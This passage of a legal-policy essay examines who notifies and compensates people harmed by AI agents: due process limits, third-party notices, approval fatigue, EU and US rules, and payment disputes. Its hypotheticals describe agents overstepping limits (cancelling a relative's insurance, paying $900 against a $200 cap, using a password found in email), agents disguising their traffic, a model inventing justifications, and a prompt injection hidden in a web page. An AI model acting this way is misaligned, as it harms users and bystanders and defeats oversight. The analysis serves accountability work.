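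How an agency pays its contractor can raise a separate problem. In January 2026, Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people, began a trial called WISeR in six states. Private companies use AI and other technology to help review requests for certain treatments, and they receive a share of the spending they prevent. Only a licensed clinician may decide that a request fails Medicare's requirements, and patients keep their ordinary appeal rights.

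In *Schweiker v. McClure* (1982), the Supreme Court let private insurance companies choose the officers who heard disputes over Medicare claims. One reason was that the federal government paid the claims, so the companies had no financial stake in refusing them. A company that earns more when Medicare pays less does have such a stake. The clinician's role reduces the danger, but only if the clinician has time to disagree with the software. If agents later handled these reviews from start to finish, the case for an independent reviewer would be even stronger.

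#### A citizen's agent

An agent may instead act for a member of the public dealing with the government. Suppose Dana's agent files her tax return late. In *United States v. Boyle* (1985), an executor relied on a lawyer who missed the deadline for an estate tax return. The Supreme Court held that this reliance did not excuse the penalty, since anyone can check whether a return was filed on time. It distinguished such reliance from reasonably following a professional's mistaken advice on tax law. In 2023 a federal appeals court applied *Boyle* to a taxpayer whose accountant had failed to file his returns electronically. A user whose AI agent missed a deadline would probably not be excused either, consistent with the general rule that lawyers' mistakes bind their clients.

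The agency may still owe the user a fair procedure before it acts on wrong information. If Dana received food aid and her agent reported her income as $4,000 a month when it was $400, the state would have to send her an adequate notice and offer a hearing before ending the aid. The state would be taking away her benefit, as in Barry's case, although she would have less reason than Barry to complain about the source of the error.

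Dana would have less protection if the agent asked to withdraw her from the programme. Federal Medicaid rules normally require the state to send notice at least 10 days before it ends someone's coverage. The state can shorten this period if it receives a clear written statement, signed by the beneficiary, that they no longer want services. The drafters evidently assumed the beneficiary would know what they were giving up. If an agent submitted that statement while trying to tidy up Dana's insurance, the state could treat her withdrawal as voluntary and end her coverage without the advance notice that might have revealed the mistake. Agencies could prevent this cheaply by confirming withdrawals with the person directly, through a channel the agent does not control.

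Agents could also help people use the rights they already have. In *Goldberg*, the court quoted the view that few people who depend on welfare have the security, awareness, tenacity and ability that an appeal demands. An agent could watch for a notice, explain it and request a hearing before the deadline. But if agents requested hearings for nearly everyone, the cost to the government would rise, and under *Mathews* a higher cost is a reason to require less procedure. Landau and colleagues mention a related risk, that AI bots could flood agencies with comments on proposed rules. Agencies will need ways to handle more appeals without making appeals harder for people who have no agent.

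### Why the Constitution does not reach Dana's agent

Constitutional due process restricts government. A private party must comply only if its conduct counts as "state action", and the Supreme Court has interpreted that term narrowly. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), a private company in Pennsylvania cut off a customer's electricity without what she considered adequate notice and a hearing. The state closely regulated the company, which had something like a local monopoly. The Court still held that the company had acted privately, because the state had approved its general terms but had not ordered it to cut off customers in this way.

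*American Manufacturers Mutual Insurance v. Sullivan* (1999) is closer to the insurance example. Pennsylvania let private insurers withhold payment for an injured worker's treatment while a reviewer considered whether the treatment was necessary. The court rejected the workers' due process claim because the law allowed insurers to withhold payment but left the choice to them. Regulating Dana's insurer or the agent's provider would therefore not be enough to give Lee a constitutional claim over the cancelled policy.

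Courts have more recently recognised a few exceptions. A private company can be a state actor if it performs a function that has traditionally belonged exclusively to the state, if the government compels the specific act, or if the company acts jointly with the government. Running a shopping or household agent fits none of these. The exceptions could matter more if, for example, a state required people to use one company's agent to claim benefits and the agent decided who was eligible.

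Due process can also apply when a private party uses public officials to take something from someone else. In *Fuentes v. Shevin* (1972), sellers who claimed that customers had missed payments could have a sheriff seize the goods before the customers had any hearing. The Social Security Administration's reprint of *Mathews* describes *Fuentes* as a suit between private parties in which the first decision required more than a one-sided proceeding before a court clerk. If a creditor's AI agent applied for a seizure order, the court and the sheriff would owe the debtor due process, whatever the agent's status. The debtor would have no such protection if the same agent closed the debtor's private account.

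This limit is peculiar to constitutional law. Legislators can impose similar duties on private companies, as the GDPR does.

### Whether private companies should follow similar principles

*Technological Due Process* (2008), by the law professor Danielle Citron, presents the best-known version of the argument about software and focuses on government. Programmers who turn policy into code can change the policy without anyone noticing, and in Colorado's benefits system they encoded more than 900 incorrect rules. Ordinary hearings correct such errors one person at a time, and the public cannot comment on code it never sees. Citron's proposed remedies include records that show which rules produced a decision, a requirement that hearing officers explain their reliance on a computer's output, and public testing of the software.

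Citron and Frank Pasquale extended the argument to private companies in *The Scored Society* (2014), a paper on credit scores and similar ratings. They wanted people to be able to see and challenge the scores that affect them, and regulators to be able to test the scoring systems. They reasoned that a private score can determine whether someone gets a home or a job, and that the person cannot easily escape it by choosing another company. Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz made a similar proposal for companies that use large datasets to make predictions about people.

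This has a long precedent in statute. Landau and colleagues recount that computers gave banks much more information about borrowers in the 1960s, and that Congress responded with the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which gave people access to their credit reports and rights over them. The Act required some of the protections of due process, for a particular kind of record and a known kind of harm, without Congress having to call credit agencies state actors.

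One objection is that private relationships depend on the freedom to end them. People may cancel a subscription, leave a tenancy or stop paying for a relative's phone without holding a hearing, and requiring one would be oppressive. This is a strong argument against imposing due process on Dana. It is a weaker argument against imposing it on a company that runs the same agent for millions of people, because the company can build a safeguard once and has no personal relationship with Lee to protect.

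A second objection is that dissatisfied users can switch to another agent, whereas welfare recipients cannot switch to another welfare office. Competition may well improve agents that make obvious and frequent mistakes. It works less well for rare and serious errors, which few users experience before choosing a product, and it does not help Lee, who is not a customer.

Critics also doubt that some of the proposed procedures would work. Joshua Kroll and colleagues argued in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that publishing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient to hold a system accountable. The code may reveal little about how the system behaves with particular data, and a company can use technical methods to prove that it applied the same rules to everyone without revealing those rules. Aziz Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), questioned whether people are better off with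 a human decision-maker, who may be less accurate and more biased than a well-designed machine. Both criticisms apply to AI agents. Dana would gain little from seeing billions of model parameters, or from a review by an employee who knew less about her needs than she did.

These criticisms do little to weaken the case for notice. Michigan could have told Barry which warrant had caused the problem without publishing its program or giving every case to a human. An insurer could likewise tell Lee that it had received a request to end the cover, and wait a week before acting on it. That would add some cost and delay cancellations that everyone wanted. But a person about to lose health insurance could object while the policy was still in force, and the insurer would not have to determine whether Dana, her agent or the agent's provider had made the decision.

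## How people learn of an agent's action and challenge it

The insurer could warn Lee before ending the cover, but it may have no duty to, and a warning helps only if Lee can reach someone who can stop the change. A welfare office that ends a benefit knows what it did, holds the file and can reverse the decision. With a personal agent, the knowledge, the records and the power to reverse the decision are split among several parties. Dana gave the instruction, the agent's provider holds the record of what the software did, and only the insurer can restore the policy.

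*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) offers a method for finding where such an arrangement fails. People use agents so that they don't have to watch every step, but the less they watch, the more they depend on the software and procedures that replace their attention. Shi and DiFranzo therefore follow a single action through seven stages, which they call permission, action, trace, checkpoint, validation, recovery and contestation.

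### One cancellation in seven stages

Permission concerns who authorised the action and which accounts and people it may affect. Dana gave her agent access to the insurance account and told it to cut costs, but said nothing about changing Lee's position. Shi and DiFranzo want permissions to list people as well as resources, because access to a shared calendar does not give an agent authority to cancel someone else's meeting.

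An agent's action is the step that changes something outside the agent. Dana's agent may have opened 30 web pages and read a dozen emails, but its action was submitting the cancellation form. A trace is the evidence someone can later use to reconstruct the action. A list of clicks is a poor trace if it leaves out the instruction the agent was following or the fact that the policy covered two people.

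A checkpoint lets a person or a rule stop the action. Here it has to come before the agent submits the form, because a message afterwards would only tell Dana what she had lost. Validation is a check that does not depend on the agent's own judgment, so asking the same model again would not be enough. It would be better to have a separate program read the insurer's list of covered people and look for evidence that Lee had other insurance.

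Recovery means undoing the cancellation or making up for its effects. Contestation means Dana or Lee can dispute the cancellation and have it reviewed. All seven stages have to concern the same action. A provider might keep excellent logs, require approval for payments and run a complaints desk, but still fail Lee because cancellations need no approval and the complaint form requires an account number that Lee does not have.

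### What public documents reveal about each stage

Shi and DiFranzo also examined how much of this path an outsider can reconstruct from published material. They collected 63 documents released since 2020, of which 46 were research papers and the rest included technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. They started with known work on tool-using systems, then searched academic databases, conference proceedings and companies' own pages. Each document had to describe a system that does more than answer a prompt with text, explain at least one way the model connects to the outside world, and give enough detail to assess at least two functions. A wider search returned 917 more records, excluding duplicates. They read 15 of these and added none.

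One person did the main coding, using strict rules. A general promise of human oversight counted only as partial unless the document made clear when the review happened and for which actions. Retrying a failed task did not count as recovery. A feedback form did not count as a clear way to challenge an action unless the document described a review behind it.

| Function | Clear | Partial | Unclear | Absent | Not applicable |
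|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Monitoring or traces | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Distinguishing risky actions | 30 | 28 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Effects on third parties | 30 | 15 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Limits of authority | 17 | 38 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Privacy and surveillance | 9 | 38 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Handing over to a person | 7 | 43 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Checkpoint before the action | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 | 1 |
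| Independent validation | 4 | 36 | 20 | 2 | 1 |
| Recovery | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 | 1 |
| Contestability | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 | 0 |

The documents were much clearer about what agents can do than about how anyone stops or corrects them. This is partly a result of the selection, because every document had to explain how a model acts on the outside world, which favored tool use. A paper about a coding agent also has little reason to describe a complaints procedure, which companies are more likely to put in their terms of service or support pages. Of the 17 documents that were not research papers, 11 were clear on tools, one on checkpoints and none on recovery, which is a similar pattern but a small sample. The only document that was clear on contestability was a general work on contestable AI and did not describe a working agent.

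Shi and DiFranzo chose the documents for their detail, so the counts do not represent the whole industry. They also report no test of whether a second coder would have agreed. The audit measures only what is publicly visible, so a provider could have a capable appeals team that it has never described. But Lee would be unlikely to find that team, so for people outside the contract, whether an appeal route works depends partly on whether it is publicly visible.

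The figure for third parties is the most relevant to Lee's case. Thirty documents clearly acknowledged that agents affect people other than the user, but they seldom described how those people would learn of an action or dispute it.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), by Staufer and colleagues, found similar gaps in 30 prominent agents, based on public information and correspondence with developers. For 21 agents, it found no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI. The developers of 25 published no results from internal safety testing, and the index found no information on outside testing for 23. It covers products available at the end of 2025, so it does not include Muse or Dots.

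### What a notice would have to contain

Dana and Lee need different notices. Dana knows she has an agent and wants lower bills, so she needs to learn what she and Lee would lose through this particular saving. A useful notice to her would state that the family plan will end and when, that Lee will have no cover, and that Dana will pay a larger share of her own medical bills. It would also offer an alternative, such as keeping the plan and looking for savings elsewhere.

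Lee may not know that Dana has an agent. Shi and DiFranzo suggest that affected third parties need only a small part of the record. For Lee, that would be:

- what is changing for Lee, and from what date;
- whose authority the request relied on, and whether software made it;
- which organisation can stop or reverse the change;
- how to object, by when, and a reference number for the action.

Without the reference number, Lee would first have to persuade a call centre that a particular cancellation had happened, and only then could anyone discuss whether it was right.

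Both notices should arrive before the change takes effect. In the United States, a person who loses health cover can typically have 60 days to buy a new plan outside the usual enrolment season. If Lee heard nothing for 30 days, half that time would be gone, and any treatment in the meantime might be uninsured. Notice afterwards is enough for changes that are easy to undo, such as moving a delivery to another day.

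### Confirmation prompts and approval fatigue

The most common notice to users is a confirmation prompt, which appears before the agent acts and lets them refuse. Whether the prompt informs them depends on its content and on how many others they have already seen that day.

The best available figures come from programmers. *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 93 percent of the permission requests they receive. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), also from Anthropic, found that new users let the agent proceed without individual approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in more than 40 percent.

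Users could approve 93 percent of requests with or without checking them, since most requests may deserve approval. Suppose one request in 100 would cause harm. If users refused 7 percent of requests at random, they would still approve 93 percent of the harmful ones. Users who read each request carefully could refuse every harmful one and still approve 93 percent of requests overall. A provider that wants to know whether its prompts work therefore has to measure how often users catch the requests they should refuse.

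Turning off approvals isn't always careless either. Anthropic found that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. That suits a programmer who is watching the screen and can restore an earlier version of a file, but it suits Dana much less, because a household agent works while she is doing something else.

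Shi and DiFranzo argue for fewer and better prompts. An agent could group low-risk steps and interrupt only before the first step that is serious or hard to undo. The prompt should then show the exact change and the people it affects. "Shall I proceed?" gives too little information, and so does a prompt that tells Dana only the monthly saving. She could read "This ends Lee's health insurance on 1 March" just as quickly.

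Even a perfect prompt gives notice to Dana and not to Lee.

### Notices that Colorado and California require

Colorado's law on automated decisions requires a business to give notice before it uses the technology and again after an adverse outcome. The business can meet the first requirement with a prominent public notice close to where the transaction happens, such as a link on an application page. This works for someone applying for a loan. But a person in Lee's position never sees the link, because only another person's agent visits the page to cancel something.

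The notice after an adverse outcome is more useful. Within 30 days of the decision, the deployer must describe the decision and the software's role in plain language, explain how to get more information about the software and the data it used, and set out the consumer's rights. The deployer owes this notice to the consumer who suffers the outcome, whoever made the request. Colorado largely exempts health insurers, so a shared tenancy is a better example. If one tenant's agent gives up the lease and the landlord's software accepts without an employee reviewing the request, the other tenant has a good argument that the landlord owes them the notice.

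The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, would require the notice to state the outcome directly, as in "Bank ABC closed your checking account", and give the date it takes effect. The notice would also have to describe what any human reviewers did and identify any information the software lacked. The business could give the person's credit score and length of employment as reasons, but it could not merely cite its internal policies. A business that has two ways of reaching the person would have to use both.

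One provision would be especially demanding for businesses that use AI agents. A deployer would violate it if it could not explain how the technology influenced a decision, or could not accurately give the main reasons. A landlord whose agent read an email, consulted several records and ended a lease would need a log detailed enough to explain the decision.

The department revised the draft in October, and the final rules may differ again. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, objected that the revised version still requires deployers to name every source of personal data, including their suppliers' suppliers. A deployer that does not hold the relevant data would have 15 days to give the consumer a list of every third party that does. Crenshaw proposed letting deployers name categories of sources, identify only the party that supplied the data directly, and take 45 days. Consumer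 groups including EPIC asked for stronger rules.

Crenshaw is probably right that 15 days is short for a business with many suppliers. But disclosing only the category of source would help little when an agent is involved. If the co-tenant learned only that the landlord relied on "communications from residents", they still wouldn't know which company's agent had sent the email. Identifying the direct source, as Crenshaw suggests, would often be enough to tell them.

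California requires a fuller notice in advance. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the notice must describe how the technology works, the kinds of personal information that affect its output, any human's role, and what happens if the person opts out. The business must give this notice by the time it collects the information it plans to use. This gives an applicant a real choice, but the rule assumes that the person affected supplies the information, and Lee did not.

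### Disclosure under the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the EU AI Act, the Union's main law on AI products, imposes a narrower duty. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is already obvious. The Act also requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a form that software can detect, although the European Commission proposed giving products already on the market more time to comply.

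Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the EU AI Act has no legal category for agents. The duties it imposes depend on what a system does and whom it affects. They list customer-service agents among the systems to which Article 50 applies, and recruitment agents among the "high-risk" systems, which face many further requirements. As of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had issued no guidance specifically on agents.

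If Matt Robb's buyer had been in the EU this autumn, Article 50 would have entitled the buyer to know that Muse was writing the messages, but not whether Robb had approved the pickup. Article 50 gives Lee no such right, because the duty applies to conversations and Lee had none with Dana's agent.

### Agents and platforms that identify themselves

An insurer that does not know a request came from an agent has no reason to treat it differently from one that Dana typed herself. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) proposes that agents identify themselves and the people who authorised them, and that platforms disclose which agents they admit, what they block and why. Existing standards for logins and digital credentials could carry this information.

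Platforms and agent developers both have reasons to hide what they do. Platforms often treat all automated visitors as malicious bots, and some block or slow them without telling the user. Developers respond by making their agents harder to detect. *The AI Agent Index* found at least six agents whose traffic imitated that of an ordinary browser. Pattison and colleagues also see a legal standard forming in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, under which an agent would need permission from the platform as well as from the user. That standard would give developers a reason to hide their agents, since agents that identify themselves would risk being excluded.

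The proposal is meant to change this by tying identification to access. A user's right to use a service would create a strong presumption that the user's agent may use it too. A platform could restrict agents only to address a concrete risk, and would have to use the least restrictive means that works. Protecting the privacy of third parties would count as a legitimate reason for restrictions, but protecting the platform's competitive position would not.

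This would probably stop Dana's insurer from refusing all agents. Asking Dana to confirm any cancellation that removes another person from a policy would be easier to defend, because it addresses a known risk, takes little effort and leaves agents free to do everything else. The insurer could also write to Lee, but it would have to recognise the agent first unless it took the same step for everyone.

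People can browse many sites without giving their names. Pattison and colleagues suggest that in such cases an agent should show that someone has authorised it without revealing who. That is reasonable for reading a website, but it would be little help to a person who later needed to find out whose agent had caused a loss, unless somebody, perhaps the provider, kept a record linking the agent to its user and could be made to disclose it.

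### The right to an explanation

The leading European ruling on explaining automated decisions to the people they affect is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the EU. A mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet indicated that her credit was not good enough. She asked how the assessment worked. Under the GDPR, people subject to automated decisions can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

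The court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. A mathematical formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Explaining how far different personal data would have changed the outcome could be enough. If the company claims part of the answer is a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

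If Lee could demand such an explanation from the provider of Dana's agent, a good one might be that the agent ranked the household's payments by size, found a cheaper plan for one adult, and did not consider whether Lee had other insurance. The provider might add that the agent would have kept the plan if it had been told to save money without reducing anyone's cover. Publishing the model's parameters or a log of 400 steps would fail the test.

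An accurate answer of this kind is harder to produce for an agent than for a credit score. A scoring formula can be run again with a different income, and it gives one result. An agent may take a different route each time, so the provider might have to repeat the task many times and report how often the result changed. The record of what the agent opened and submitted is better evidence than the model's own explanation of why it cancelled the policy. Asking the model is easier, but it can write a plausible reason that played no part in what it did, and Shi and DiFranzo warn against letting the system that acted also supply the justification.

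Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the software's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". The right covers decisions that deployers base on certain high-risk systems and that have legal or similarly significant effects. It applies only where other EU law does not already give the same right. But the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so Dana would owe Lee no explanation. In health insurance, the high-risk category covers systems for assessing risk and setting prices, so it probably excludes an agent that only processes cancellations.

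The start date of Article 86 is also in doubt. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but it depends on the rules for high-risk systems. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those rules, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as insurance pricing. The postponement would not affect the GDPR right.

### What counts as human review

An explanation may show that an outcome was wrong without changing it. Colorado gives people who suffer an adverse outcome a chance to have a human reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The Colorado General Assembly defined the review in some detail. The reviewer must have authority to approve, change or override the decision, and must:

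- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available;
- have training in how to conduct the review;
- not default to the software's output;
- have enough information to understand the output's purpose, its limits, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it.

The requirement to consider primary evidence matters most for agents. An employee who sees "customer requested cancellation" in the agent's own summary and clicks "confirm" has not conducted a review in this sense. In the tenancy example, the reviewer would have to read the email that ended the lease, check whose names were on it, and perhaps call the tenants.

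The statute requires a human reviewer to be trained, have authority to override the software, look at the evidence and not defer to the software. Crenshaw complained that the draft rules on human review go beyond the statute, but counted only the training and the authority to override as statutory requirements. The law firm Ogletree Deakins (2026) read the August draft as reinforcing the independence of reviewers in employment cases.

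The phrase "commercially reasonable" leaves a larger gap. A landlord can hardly argue that ten minutes of an employee's time is too much when someone may lose a home, but a business that makes a million small decisions a month has a better argument. According to Zweifel-Keegan, California leaves less room for that argument because, subject to some exceptions, a business there must either let people opt out of the automated decision or offer an appeal to a person with authority to overturn it.

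A review is of little use if the organisation doing it lacks either the evidence or the power to act. The provider's staff can establish from the agent's trace that it misread Dana's instruction, but the insurer has the power to act on the cancellation, and its records may show only a valid request from a customer's account. A sound review would therefore need both companies, and none of the rules described here clearly obliges them to cooperate.

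### Reversing an action and compensating for it

Reversing an action restores the earlier state, while compensation leaves the change in place and makes up for the loss. Shi and DiFranzo recommend that providers work out before launch which of an agent's actions they can reverse, which they can only compensate for, and which allow neither. They also warn that undoing a step in the software does not necessarily undo its consequences. For example, a developer can restore a file but cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

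Dana's cancellation could fall into either class, depending on how quickly someone notices. If she calls the next morning, the insurer may be able to withdraw the cancellation before it takes effect. If Lee discovers the loss two months later in a hospital, the insurer could restore the policy from that day, but Lee would be left with the bill. Backdating the policy to the day it ended would come closer to a true reversal, but the insurer might refuse because it would be accepting a claim it already knew about. Someone would then have to pay Lee compensation.

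Some losses allow neither remedy. Paying Robb for the disclosure of his address might have been fair, but it would not have restored his privacy. A missed deadline for medical treatment may be similar.

Shi and DiFranzo conclude that the strictest checks should come before the actions that are hardest to repair. A week's wait before the cover ends would also allow a full reversal if Dana or Lee objected in time. Some customers would want to leave at once, for example to avoid paying twice when a new policy has already started. The insurer could let customers waive the wait themselves, but not through an agent, and only if anyone else losing cover had also agreed.

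### Whether logs and notices create new problems

The record that would help Lee could also harm Dana. To explain the cancellation, a provider might keep the emails its agent read, pictures of her bank account and details of the family's medical bills. Employees could look at them, attackers could steal them, and Dana's opponents in a lawsuit could ask a court for them. Shi and DiFranzo found that only nine of their 63 documents dealt clearly with privacy or surveillance. They also cite Chappidi and colleagues, who found that keeping records for accountability can change how people work and increase surveillance.

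They would keep one record but show each person only the part they need. Engineers might see the full sequence of steps with personal details removed. Dana would see the important actions taken in her name. Lee would see the entry about Lee's cover, but not Dana's bank balance. The provider would delete most of the material after a fixed period and keep it longer only if someone disputed an action. This would considerably reduce the risk but not remove it, because the full record has to exist somewhere until the period for complaints has passed.

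The conflict is harder to resolve when the notice itself reveals something. Suppose Dana's agent moves her to a separate health plan as she prepares to leave her abusive partner, Lee. A letter telling Lee about the change could put Dana in danger. A notice that gives only the date Lee's own cover ends, without Dana's new plan or address, would protect some of her privacy but still alert Lee. The insurer would need a way for people at risk to ask for a delay or a different procedure, and a person to handle those requests.

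Another objection is that nobody can notify everyone an agent affects. An agent that books the last table in a restaurant leaves later callers without one. An agent that sells a share slightly changes the price for other investors. Requiring notice to all these people would be absurd, and most would not want it.

That is a reason to limit the duty rather than abandon it. A workable rule could cover identifiable people who face the serious loss of something they already have, such as insurance, a home or access to an account. It would cover Lee, who was named on an existing policy, but not the later callers, who never had a table. Few of an ordinary household's transactions would meet this test. Nannini and colleagues already advise providers to list, before launch, the actions their agents can take and the people those actions affect. The same list would show where notices are needed.

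The insurer can send the notice instead of the agent. It already has a relationship with Lee and Lee's contact details. The agent may not have Lee's address, and people have good reason to distrust an unexpected message about their insurance from unknown software. In general, the organisation whose service is ending is better placed to notify the people who depend on it than the company whose agent asked for the change.

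### Who would tell Lee, and where Lee could complain

Dana is the obvious person to tell Lee about the lost cover, but she may not know about it. If her agent reports "monthly costs reduced by $310" and she reads no further, Lee could learn of the loss from a pharmacist. The agent's provider knows what the agent did, but it has no contract with Lee and may not have noticed that the action affected anyone but Dana. The insurer knows that Lee's cover has ended, and under the GDPR it would have to inform Lee of any automated decision that the regulation covers. In the United States, neither Colorado's law nor California's would clearly require a notice to Lee, because of their exemptions for health insurance.

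Lee should complain first to the insurer, since only the insurer can restore the policy. Lee should ask for the date and source of the request, a copy of it, and a review by an employee. The insurer may reply that Dana was entitled to remove Lee and that it cannot discuss her account. Dana could overcome much of this resistance by joining the complaint, but she may not do so if the two have separated.

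State insurance departments in the US take consumer complaints and can require an insurer to respond. A department could examine whether the insurer followed its own rules and state law, but it would have no obvious power over the company that made Dana's agent. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page links to a general complaint form, and only that office can enforce the state's law on automated decisions. The office must usually give a company 60 days to fix a correctable violation before acting, which is too slow for someone who needs treatment next week.

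In the EU, Lee could complain free of charge to a data protection authority about the insurer, the provider or both. Lee could also ask each company for the personal data it holds. The insurer would have to answer, but the provider might reply that it only processes data for Dana and that Lee should ask her. The authority would then have to settle whether that is true before dealing with the cancellation.

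Lee could also write to the provider's support desk, though most of these serve only account holders. A provider could fix this with a public form for people who are not customers. They would enter the date, the business involved and what changed, and an employee would search for the matching action without revealing anything about the user. To keep strangers from using the form to spy on someone, the provider could send its findings to the insurer, which can check that Lee was on the policy and restore the cover.

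## Disputing a payment made by an agent

If Dana's agent had overspent instead of cancelling a policy, she could have called her bank, which would have had to follow a set procedure. In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, which implements it, govern how banks handle consumers' reports of errors and limit what consumers can lose to unauthorised transfers. They cover most electronic payments from a consumer's bank account, including debit card purchases and online bill payments, but not most wire transfers.

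Under these rules, Dana can dispute the payment whether a person, a program or a thief sent it, and it doesn't matter whether the payment was a decision about her. But a refund depends on whether the transfer was authorised, and Congress wrote that test long before consumers had software that could choose what to buy.

### How a bank handles a dispute

A dispute under Regulation E has four steps:

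1. The customer reports the error by phone or in writing, within 60 days of the bank sending the first statement that shows it. The bank can ask for written confirmation of a phone call within 10 business days.
2. The bank has 10 business days to investigate. It must correct an error within one business day of finding it, and report the result within three business days of finishing.
3. A bank that needs more time can take up to 45 days, or 90 for debit card purchases and some other transfers. In return, it must provisionally credit the disputed money to the account within the first 10 business days. It can hold back up to $50 if it has reason to think the transfer was unauthorised.
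4. If the bank finds no error, it must explain why in writing and provide the documents it relied on if the customer asks. It can then take back the provisional credit after notifying the customer.

With provisional credit, the customer doesn't go without the money during a long investigation. Nothing similar would restore Lee's health cover while the insurer looked into a complaint. But customers can't always use the credit. The National Consumer Law Center (2026), which represents low-income consumers, told Congress in August that some customers' banks had frozen the credited amount, or the whole account, within hours.

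How much a customer can lose depends mainly on how quickly she reports the problem. If someone steals Dana's card or password and she tells the bank within two business days of learning of the theft, she can lose at most $50. If she waits longer, she can lose up to $500, but the amount above $50 covers only later transfers that a prompt report would have prevented. If she has not reported an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the bank sending a statement that shows it, she can lose the full amount of any further transfers that an earlier report would have prevented.

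Carelessness does not raise these limits, so even a customer who writes their PIN on their debit card keeps the protection. If the dispute reaches court, the bank has to prove that the transfer was authorised.

### What counts as unauthorised

Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised if a person other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. Actual authority is the power the consumer really gave, so a bank cannot rely only on the appearance of permission.

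An exception takes away much of that protection. A transfer does not count as unauthorised if it was made by someone to whom the consumer gave ("furnished") a card, code or other means of access to the account. The exception applies until the consumer tells the bank that the person's transfers are no longer authorised. If Dana gives her brother her card and PIN to withdraw $40 and he takes $400, she is liable for all of it. The bank could not have known about the $40 limit, and she chose to trust him.

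It is unclear how this exception applies to software. Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, so an AI agent is not a person. The payment could therefore count as one Dana made herself with a tool, in which case it was authorised. Or it could count as one made by the agent's provider, which is an organisation, with a login that Dana had furnished. Dana bears the loss on either reading. On the second, she should tell her bank when she stops using the agent, because disconnecting it in the provider's app may not end her liability.

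Dana has a better argument if she never gave the agent the means to pay. For example, she might have connected it through a service that could only read her balance, only for the agent to use a password it found in her email. Her position is also stronger if hackers steal her login from the provider, because she gave it to the provider and not to them. The outcome is less clear if an attacker hides instructions in a web page that trick the agent into paying. The payment comes from software that Dana allowed into her account, but she could argue that the attacker initiated it. According to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*, financial services lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

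### A $200 limit and a $900 payment

Suppose Dana tells her agent to buy a used washing machine for up to $200. The agent logs in to her bank account with the password she gave it and pays a seller $900.

If the transfer counts as authorised, the bank owes her nothing. It might credit the $900 while it investigates, but it could take the money back once it found that she had shared her login. She would be liable for the whole payment, not just the $700 above her limit. She could still ask the seller to take the machine back, or try to recover the loss from the provider.

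If the transfer counts as unauthorised, she gets back at least $850 of the $900, even if she takes three weeks to report it, because the money had already gone and a faster report would not have stopped it. She might recover all of it, since the $50 and $500 limits on customer liability are for lost or stolen cards and codes, and nobody stole hers.

The higher limit matters when payments continue. Suppose a thief used her password to send $900. Ten business days after she learned of the theft, she still hadn't told the bank, and the thief sent another $900. She could lose $50 of the first payment and $450 of the second, for a total of $500.

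Dana would also need to refuse or return the washing machine. If she keeps it, she has benefited from the transfer, which then no longer meets the definition of unauthorised.

If a customer has given an agent their login, a payment the agent makes is more likely to count as authorised under the current wording. The justification is that the bank cannot see limits the customer gave only to the agent. This is reasonable when the agent uses the customer's own password. It would be much less reasonable if the bank had issued the agent a separate credential with a $200 limit and then let a $900 payment through.

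A company other than a bank can also have duties under Regulation E if it issues a means of access to an account and agrees with consumers to provide electronic transfers. An agent's operator could fall under these rules, depending on how the agent's payment feature works. The company investigating the dispute might then also hold the record of what the user asked the agent to do, which a bank normally lacks.

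### Credit cards and chargebacks

Different rules apply if the agent pays with a credit card. Federal law limits a cardholder's loss from unauthorised use to $50, but a use is authorised if the person using the card had actual, implied or apparent authority. A seller or card issuer could argue that Dana gave her agent apparent authority by giving it the card details.

Credit cards help her more when the seller is at fault. She can dispute a charge for goods that never arrived or were not what the seller agreed to deliver, and withhold the disputed amount while the issuer investigates. The issuer must resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, and in no more than 90 days.

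Card networks also have their own procedure, the chargeback, in which the cardholder's bank reverses a payment and the seller's bank takes the money from the seller. The seller can contest this with evidence, such as a delivery record. Chargebacks cover fraud, processing errors and several kinds of failure by the seller, and apply to many debit cards as well as credit cards.

A chargeback can help when a seller fails to keep a bargain, but it is poorly suited to disputes over an agent making a purchase the person didn't want. In the $900 example, Dana could probably win a chargeback if the seller had advertised the machine for $200 and charged $900, or had never delivered it. She would probably lose if the seller had advertised it for $900 and delivered it as described, because her complaint would be about her own agent and the seller would have good evidence for keeping the money.

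Card companies can choose to offer more protection. According to the website State of AI, American Express introduced protection for purchases by AI agents in April 2026, but only for registered agents.

### European and British payment rules

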